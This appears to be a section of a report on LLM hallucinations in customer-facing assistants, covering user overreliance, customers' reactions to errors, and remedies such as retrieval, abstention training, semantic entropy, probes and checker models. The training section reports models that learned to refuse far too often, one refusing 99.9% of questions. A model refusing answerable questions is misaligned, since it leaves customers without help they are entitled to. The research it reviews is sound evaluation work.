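Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions, which the researchers had chosen to cover every level of confidence in the model, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. About 200 of the participants had multiple-choice questions and then also gave their own answer. In 82% of cases they gave the model's. The models were right about half the time, so the published figures imply roughly this result for every 100 questions:

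| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant kept the model's answer | 43 | 39 |
| Participant chose a different answer | 7 | 11 |

The participants accepted about 78% of the model's wrong answers, not much less than the 86% of right answers. When they overruled the model, they were correct only a third of the time.

Participants who saw the model's normal explanations were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right answer the higher estimate about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about which answers to doubt that the explanations didn't convey.

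Participants trusted an answer more when it came with a short explanation than with none, and more still when the explanation was long (about 64 to 115 words). But they told right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (54%) than with no explanation (57%). Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge that the exam questions required. A customer who can check an answer against the returns page should do better if she does so.

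A shopping task gave a similar result. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 people to choose the better car from each of five pairs for an imaginary delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. In the last pair, the tool tended to confuse a Toyota's cargo space with the seats up and its cargo space with the seats down. When the tool was reliable, its users chose about as well as the search engine users and finished faster. They relied too much on its wrong figure for the Toyota, but still reported a more satisfying experience overall. Participants received $4 however well they chose, so they had less reason to check than someone buying a car.

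In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted a chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people were slightly more confident and asked fewer follow-up questions when the assistant's answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers may have matched what participants already believed. If so, the jacket customer is least likely to question the reply she hoped for.

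People who notice something odd in a chatbot's answer may still accept it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's replies and recorded what 77 participants did on screen. According to a review of such research, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), those who relied most on the chatbot pasted whole paragraphs into their work, and some accepted a falsehood after visibly hesitating over it.

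People can also fail to benefit from a model that can answer correctly on its own. In a medical trial by Bean and colleagues, described in the same review, models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary sources. A model's benchmark score can therefore greatly overstate how much customers benefit from using it.

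### Expressions of doubt, warnings and sources

People respond to doubt when a model expresses it. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose with each step. When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, participants were much better at judging which answers were right. Their own answers were no more accurate, though, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the correct one. A customer who knows an answer is doubtful could still ask a member of staff.

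Models rarely express doubt so helpfully on their own. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models seldom hedged, and a study in which they reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), phrases such as "probably" often don't match a model's internal confidence. Letting software choose the phrase based on a tested confidence score would probably serve customers better than letting the model choose it.

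A general warning, the cheapest measure, has the weakest and most mixed evidence in the review by Blanchard and colleagues. The review includes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, in which showing some medical students the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a countermeasure made people more sceptical of AI in general, but they were still influenced by the particular falsehoods they read.

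*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information" and appeared under every piece of advice. Blanchard and colleagues report that it reduced overreliance in some tests, which involved 400 people solving logic and estimation problems. But participants generally became no better at separating good advice from bad, and some grew more confident after a poor decision. Such a warning can also lead people to reject correct answers, and it may lose its effect as users learn to ignore a notice that never changes. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that some users take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

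More specific help seems to work better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased it on correct ones, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both. The links have to work and lead somewhere useful. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the system tended to fail. Spatharioti and colleagues found that marking doubtful statements in colour substantially raised the share of errors people spotted. A shop could, for example, put a link to the sale exceptions under every answer about returns. However, few of the experiments involved a company's own assistant, and customers may trust a shop's statements about itself more than an anonymous chatbot's.

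### How customers react to an error

Unnoticed errors in product summaries can increase sales, and a shop that watched only its sales figures would then mistake them for an improvement. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that summaries by language models changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases, tending to make it more positive. People were 32% more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a summary than after reading the original review, according to TUN's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds*.

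Customers who recognise an error react very differently. Abbas, Junaid and Smerat tested this in a European study published in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research* in August 2026. Nordqvist (2026) describes the study's design in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*. The researchers first interviewed 25 consumers who had encountered false AI output while shopping. They then had 590 people in 15 countries read a scenario in which a shopping assistant gave either an accurate or an invented recommendation. Participants' sense that the assistant had failed to meet expectations averaged 4.48 after the invented recommendation and 2.18 after the accurate one.

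The researchers also modelled how that reaction might affect behaviour. People who felt let down became more sceptical, rated the assistant as less competent and trusted it less. Those whose trust fell most were the least willing to buy the product or use the assistant again, and the most likely to complain about it to others. Once the model included the change in trust, exposure to the error had no significant direct effect on these intentions, which suggests that the error affected them through trust. The researchers showed a random selection of participants a notice about how the system worked, but it did not significantly soften the reaction.

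Travel advice produced the same pattern. Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), in *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, showed 1,004 people a ChatGPT itinerary for Barcelona. One group also read that a recommended restaurant did not exist and that two other pieces of advice were wrong. Even so, this group's rating of ChatGPT's accuracy was only 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale. To estimate how much of an error's effect runs through trust, the researchers multiplied two coefficients:

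effect through trust = effect of the error on trust × effect of trust on intention = −0.279 × 0.704 ≈ −0.20

The same method gives an effect of only about −0.02 for a longer path, in which the error lowers perceived accuracy, then usefulness, then trust. The paper emphasises this path, but by its own figures the effect through loss of trust alone is more than ten times as large.

In both studies the researchers assigned the error at random but not the level of trust. Participants reported trust and intentions in the same questionnaire, and someone who had already decided against the product might have given low marks for both. Participants also spent none of their own money. The experiments therefore establish more firmly that a known error lowers trust than that lost trust reduces sales.

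A second experiment by Rejón-Guardia and colleagues, with 241 students, also gave participants a story about how the trip turned out. Willingness to follow the advice averaged 4.94 after a good outcome and 3.33 after a bad one. The paper concludes that an error and a bad outcome do extra damage when combined, but that interaction was not significant (p = 0.183). The experiment shows more clearly that people judge advice by what happens to them, so the jacket customer may think well of the assistant until the shop sends her parcel back.

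Neither the European study nor the travel study compared a chatbot with a human adviser. In earlier experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people were quicker to abandon a forecasting tool than a person after seeing either make mistakes. However, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people blamed a brand less for harm caused by an algorithm's error than for harm caused by a human's, because they held the algorithm less responsible. This leniency shrank when the algorithm seemed more human. A customer might therefore stop using a shop's assistant but forgive the shop, though less readily if the assistant had a human name like Cursor's "Sam".

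### What surveys count

Google and the Ad Council, a US non-profit that produces public-service advertising, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking its output, 75% said they checked it at least some of the time. Google sells AI products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

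*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that seems to contradict this, in which 66% of employees relied on output without verifying it. Both findings can be true, because someone who checks one answer in five belongs in both groups. People may also overstate how careful they are. Of those who answered Google's question, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious, which does not protect them against a convincing error such as "60 days".

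Respondents disliked being told that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. They preferred to be told to verify the results, and some wanted to know how. These responses show which wording people like, but a notice they like may still not change what they do.

Figures on how often customers encounter errors come mainly from vendors. *How to build chatbot trust*, a page by the chatbot vendor Ochatbot, cites a late 2025 survey by Talkdesk, which sells customer-service software. In the survey, 24% of holiday shoppers said a chatbot had given them a biased or incorrect recommendation. Of those, 19% said they would not shop with the brand again, which is fewer than 5% of all the shoppers surveyed. Because each shopper may have asked many questions, the 24% is not an error rate. It also excludes shoppers who believed a wrong answer and never learned it was wrong.

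Other figures measure consumers' reactions rather than errors. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten products that AI assistants suggested, though people also reject accurate suggestions. The fashion-trade article *When AI shares incorrect information, 58 percent of shoppers blame the brand* (Hendriksz) reports whom shoppers say they would blame, which is weaker evidence than lost sales.

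Nearly a third of respondents to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* said their organisation had suffered negative consequences from inaccurate AI. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its survey covers every business use, including internal ones. Respondents can report only the harm they know about, so companies that check their assistants carefully may report more of it.

Questionnaires can also measure how reliable an assistant seems to its users. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents one with five pairs of statements, one positive and one negative about the same quality. Contradictory answers to a pair indicate a careless respondent. In 386 evaluations by 193 people who had tried to provoke hallucinations, factual accuracy scored 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, the ability to verify sources 0.18, and the absence of deceptive presentation 0.09.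 Müller and colleagues have not yet compared the scores with error rates. A shop could use the scale to find out what annoys customers, but an assistant that misleads people convincingly might score well.

### Whether people check a more accurate model less

Some evidence supports OpenAI's 2023 prediction that people would come to trust models too much as the models became more truthful. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams, with one, three or five of the attempts failing. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

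| Failures seen | Average bid | Expected reward at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People relied more on the tool that failed less, but their bids rose by only 6 cents between the worst and the best tool, while the expected reward rose by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have disliked risk, which could explain some of the caution. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people checked its work. The closest evidence on checking is a handful of comments in Google's survey from people who checked at first but stopped as their trust grew.

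OpenAI's further claim, that better models could do more harm, is harder to support. The participants given exam questions already accepted 78% of wrong answers, so a model that cut errors by more than 22% would leave fewer undetected errors even if its users stopped checking. The claim is more plausible if a better reputation leads people to ask more questions, or more important ones. If an assistant's error rate halves but people ask it three times as many questions, it gives 50% more wrong answers.

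None of these experiments followed customers for months while an assistant improved. A company could settle the question by randomly assigning customers to a more accurate or a less accurate version, then recording how often they opened the linked policy page and how many wrong answers they acted on. It would also have to correct those answers before anyone lost money. The participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment saw immediately whether each attempt had failed, but a shop's customers often learn of an error weeks later or never. Their trust may therefore depend more on how the assistant sounds than on how often it is right.

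## Trials of methods to prevent or catch errors

Customers accept most of the wrong answers they get, so a deployer can't count on them to catch errors. It can try to prevent the model from writing false replies, or to stop those replies before customers see them. All the methods have drawbacks, and often they also keep some correct answers from reaching the customer.

### Retrieval and outdated pages

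Retrieval gives the model the facts it needs, but how much this helps varies widely. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) replayed 100 past support conversations. With basic retrieval, 5.3% of replies contained a claim that the retrieved articles didn't support. LinkedIn's full system, which makes the model answer from those articles instead of its memory, lowered this to under 0.1%. It also raised the share of complete replies from 78.7% to 87.8%. However, even a system that made no errors in 100 conversations could still fail in about 3% of all conversations.

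A field test of a Korean financial service had a much worse result. According to *K-FinHallu* (2026), assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 replies for various errors, including outdated source documents. Experts inspected 434 of these and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which suggests a rate of about 21.9% across all replies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, cites rates of up to 33% for legal research tools. It explains that the retrieved passages may be on the right topic but lack the answer, or may contradict each other.

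Retrieval can make a model less accurate if the retrieved page is out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, 70 of them about platform policies. They gave models an outdated document for questions the models had answered correctly without one. In one experiment, this made Llama wrong in 30% of cases and Qwen in 37%. An explicit instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. A shop's AI assistant normally has such an instruction, and it rarely knows the current policy from training.

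Favouring newer documents in the search results lowered the error rate by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, even when the dates were accurate. Stating when a rule stopped applying worked much better. For each of 50 rule changes, Ahmed and colleagues showed models one old document with a question dated before or after the change. The dates alone had little effect. When the text gave the old rule's end date, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

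A shop should therefore delete its old 45-day page or mark it clearly with an end date. Search software alone is unlikely to solve the problem. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that search by meaning gives a "30 days" policy and its "60 days" replacement nearly the same score. It cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions and answered 90% of questions correctly on a test of such changes, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

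### Citations, quotations and approved answers

Deployers can require the model to cite a source for each claim so that customers or software can check it, but the cited source may not support the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which 50 to 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support. The paper also describes a study by van Dort and Heuss in which a model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

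Exact quotations are easier for software to check. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from medical guidelines and back up every claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one exact quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 76% of its claims. Most of the other claims had partial support.

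Many of the claims were sound, but the model had quoted too little to support them. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85%. A shop that blocked every reply with an incomplete quotation would block many correct replies.

A stricter option is to send only answers that staff have approved in advance, as the customer-service assistant of Wu, Li and colleagues does. The model then can't invent a returns period, but it can still pick the wrong answer. Staff also have to write and update the answers, and an approved answer can be wrong, as Air Canada's may have been.

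### Training a model to abstain

Like most benchmarks, ordinary reinforcement learning may score "I don't know" no better than a false answer. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, much like the scoring rule with a confidence threshold of 50%.

This method can go wrong during training. The software compares several replies to the same question and reinforces the better ones. When every reply to a hard question is either wrong or an abstention, the abstentions always score higher. *KARL* (2026) found that this can make a model abstain far too often early in training. Once it abstains every time, its replies all get the same score and it stops learning. In one experiment from *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of the time.

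A low hallucination rate is weak evidence that abstention training has worked, because a model can achieve one by answering very few questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, so it gives a wrong answer to 0.05% of all questions. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, so it gives a wrong answer to 8%. The second model might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

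For a fair comparison, the researchers adjusted the methods so that the models answered the same share of questions. They used three open models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 26.9% of the answers from models trained with TruthRL were wrong, compared with 31.3% for the same models without this training when a filter withheld their least certain answers. The trained models did better because they had learned to answer more questions correctly, not because they had become better at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions they declined were ones the original model had got wrong, almost the same share as with the filter.

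Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer accurately and used a separate filter to decide when to abstain. The error rate was 26.0%, slightly lower than TruthRL's. A deployer can also change the filter's threshold at any time, whereas even retraining TruthRL with a different reward usually changed the share of questions answered by less than five percentage points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that changing the reward gave direct control over the balance between accuracy and errors, so the effect of changing the reward seems to depend on the training set-up.

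### Disagreement between answers and signals inside the model

A filter needs some way to estimate whether an answer is right. Semantic entropy does this by having the model answer the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how much they disagree:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose an assistant answers the returns question ten times, and six answers mean 30 days, three mean 60 and one means 14. H is then about 0.90. If all ten mean 30 days, H is 0, even if they are worded differently. The software can transfer the customer when H is above a chosen limit.

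Filtering answers by semantic entropy worked well in the experiments of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Of the answers it withheld, 84.6% were wrong, compared with 59.5% for a filter based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. But the model has to write several answers to every question, which costs money and can delay the reply. The method also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. New York City's chatbot gave ten testers the same wrong answer about housing vouchers, so its semantic entropy on that question would have been close to zero.

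A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model's answer is right. Developers train it on answers they have marked as right or wrong. It adds almost no delay and led to better decisions overall than semantic entropy in the same experiments, although semantic entropy was better for some models and questions. Developers have to retrain the probe whenever they change the model. A deployer that uses a closed model through an online service usually can't use a probe because it can't see the activations.

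### Which errors the methods catch

Kim and colleagues argue that studies of methods to prevent or catch errors often measure the wrong thing. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error as hallucination, 21% any departure from a supplied text, and 4% inconsistency within a reply. The team also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

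Their alternative is to classify errors by rewording the question, and they found that about ten rewordings were enough for stable results. They sort questions that the model first answered wrongly into three groups:

- If any version gets the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The model has the fact but doesn't reliably use it.
- If every version gets a confident wrong answer, it is a "confabulation", a narrower meaning than NIST's. The model probably lacks the fact or can't reach it.
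- If no version gets the right answer but at least one makes the model express doubt, it is "expressed uncertainty", which the team doesn't count as hallucination.

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia questions without documents. The next table gives the average results for methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty. Correction rates are shares of the errors that a method had detected.

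| Type of error | Missed by detectors | Missed when one version of the instructions allowed "I don't know" | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 36% | 36% | 30% |
| Confabulation | 34% | 50% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 23% | 31% | 0% |

Correction worked far better on errors that rewording the question could fix than on confabulations, which are defined as errors that rewording can't fix. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. The difference also appeared with methods that don't reword anything, and none of the methods saw the alternative versions of the questions, so the definition alone doesn't seem to explain it.

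On average, the detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors, but they differed so much that the averages don't predict how any particular product will perform. The labels also apply to questions rather than single replies, so a model may have answered the original question confidently and expressed doubt only when answering another version. A company would want to catch that confident answer. The results therefore don't prove that the detectors mostly flag replies in which the model admits doubt.

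An overall detection rate can mislead a company choosing a detector. Suppose a vendor tests a detector on 100 bad replies, of which 60 openly express doubt and 40 are confident errors. If the detector catches 57 of the doubtful replies and 16 of the confident errors, its detection rate is 73%. But customers can see the doubt for themselves, and the detector misses 60% of the errors that would fool them. The company should ask for separate results for the two kinds of reply, or test the detector on confident errors from its own conversations.

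Detectors that relied on doubt the model expressed in words were the worst at catching confabulations, while those that used its internal signals were the best of the uncertainty-based methods. If a deployer can't access those signals, checking replies against documents is a better choice for these errors.

Rewording a question can also help a shop decide what to fix. If some of ten versions of a question about a jacket's zip get the right part number, better instructions may be enough. If none do, the shop probably needs to add the number to its help pages. An error that appears in every version could also come from an outdated page, so staff should first check what the assistant retrieved.

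### Checks by a second model or by rules

A second model can compare a reply with the source text, but developers have to balance missed errors against false alarms. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) tested a checker that looks for evidence in several rounds, using claims from book summaries. When the checker rejected a claim after one negative verdict, it caught 86.5% of the unsupported claims, but only 44% of the claims it rejected were unsupported. When it required three negative verdicts in a row, it caught 71% of the unsupported claims, and 76% of the claims it rejected were unsupported.

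The company also has to decide what to do with a rejected claim. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared deleting such claims with having a model rewrite them. One answer stated that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source gave only the possible prison term. Deletion removed the whole statement, while rewriting kept the prison term and dropped the date.

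One study applied two methods, deletion and rewriting, to 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting kept 80%. By one judge model's ratings, deletion lowered the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points and rewriting by 28. By another judge's ratings, the reductions were only 4 and 2 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Both methods also made unnecessary edits, and the system changed 83.5% of the flagged answers that people had found to be free of hallucinations.

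Mulakkayala and colleagues also used a simple rule to reject any rewrite that contained a number, date or name missing from the source. A shop could apply the same rule to its assistant's replies. The rule would block a reply that said "60 days" if the returns page contained only the number 30, but not if the page also mentioned a 60-day warranty.

Formal rules can check the decision itself. For the jacket, the shop's software could use

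return allowed = (days since purchase ≤ 30) and (not a sale item)

The order record shows 21 days and a sale item, so the result is "no", and the software can require the reply to state that the customer can't return the jacket. This would stop the reply that left out the exception, even though each of its sentences is true. The shop has to write a rule for every policy it wants to check and keep the rules up to date. If a model has to interpret the reply before the software can apply the rule, the model may misread it. In *GANDR* (2026), a model that audited legal claims chose exactly the same label as law-trained annotators only 45.8% of the time, although the model and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked enough support.

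### Why most flagged replies can be correct

When errors are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's replies are wrong, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. For 10,000 replies, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct replies | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
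| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged replies are wrong, or about 27%. In general,

share of flagged replies that are wrong = r × c ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the assistant's error rate, c is the share of wrong replies that the detector catches, and f is the share of correct replies that it wrongly flags.

The detector can still be useful, since only about 0.2% of the replies it lets through are wrong. Whether it pays for itself depends on the costs. In the earlier example, a correct answer saved the shop £10 compared with a transfer to staff, and a wrong one cost it £30. If staff handle all 670 flagged conversations, the shop avoids £5,400 in losses from wrong answers but gives up £4,900 in savings from correct ones, for a net gain of £500. If fewer than about 1.8% of answers were wrong, the shop would lose money by using this detector.

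Detectors can look much better in published results than they would in use, because researchers often test them on data with many errors. The detector that Mulakkayala and colleagues used to select answers caught 78.5% of those with hallucinations and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Because about 35% of the answers in that test contained hallucinations, 80.8% of its flags were right. If it performed the same way in a shop where 2% of replies were wrong, only about 14% of its flags would be right, and transferring all the flagged conversations would cost the shop more than the errors did.

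The shop can reduce the share of false alarms by using a detector only where errors are common. If 6% of replies about refunds are wrong, about 53% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct. If customers can wait, staff could also review flagged replies before they are sent. Another option is to run a second check that makes different mistakes from the detector.

### Transfers to staff and the loss of useful answers

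Transferring a customer to staff helps only if the customer reaches someone who can answer. Wang and colleagues compared LinkedIn's new support system with the old one for two weeks, with users randomly assigned. On 356 labelled cases, the share of requests sent to the right support team rose from 38.2% to 68.8%, so nearly a third still went to the wrong team. The share of product questions that the assistant resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%.

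That second figure doesn't show that more answers were correct, since a customer who believes a false answer has no reason to ask for a human. LinkedIn's satisfaction scores didn't fall either, but customers can give a good rating before they discover an error. Feedback given in hindsight is meant to solve this problem. The new system also combined several changes, so the test can't show which of them helped.

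Abstaining more often has a similar drawback that is easy to miss, because a company rarely sees the correct answers it withheld. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a result from Bang and colleagues' *HalluLens*, in which one Llama model had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* provides enough data to count both gains and losses. It tested Qwen3-14B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, with confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. One version had the threshold in its instructions. Another used a filter based on the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. A third used a selector, a separately trained copy of the model that judged each answer. The table gives the average number of answers per 100 questions,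 calculated from the published rates.

| Method | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong | NQ-Open, correct | NQ-Open, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the instructions | 45.3 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 42.3 |
| Filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave about 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the model with the threshold in its instructions, but also 19 fewer correct ones. In the shop example, a correct answer saves £10 and a wrong one costs £30. Compared with sending all 100 questions to staff, the selector would therefore save about £130, while the model with only the instructions would lose about £570. If a wrong answer cost only £10, the selector's advantage over that model would shrink from about £700 to about £110.

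On NQ-Open, the shop would lose money with all three methods, so it should send every question to staff. The researchers had trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, and it didn't work well enough on NQ-Open's questions. Part of the apparent loss may come from the grading, which marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording. A shop should still calibrate any such filter on its own customers' questions, and again when its products or policies change.

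### Which remedy fits which reply

No single method would deal with all the replies that the jacket customer might get.

| Reply | What could help | What would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| "60 days", which no page contains | Retrieving the current page, checking claims or numbers against it, sending an approved answer | A citation that nobody checks |
| "45 days", from an outdated page | Deleting the page or marking when the rule ended | More retrieval from the same pages, exact quotations, fact checks against the old page |
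| "30 days", without the sale exception | A formal rule that uses the order record, an approved answer that includes the exception | Fact checks of each sentence, exact quotations |
| An unnecessary transfer | Better retrieval, a lower confidence threshold | More training to abstain |
| An unauthorised 20% discount | A limit in the discount tool's software | Retrieval, semantic entropy, fact checks against the returns page |
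| The correct answer | No remedy needed | A detector may block it by mistake |

Semantic entropy and probes could catch the 60-day reply if the model was guessing. They are much less likely to catch the 45-day reply, because the model is copying a clear statement and would probably give the same answer each time. A fact checker would also miss the error unless the shop gave it the current policy from a separate source. If the shop can keep one reliable copy of the policy for the checker, it could give the assistant the same copy and avoid the error.
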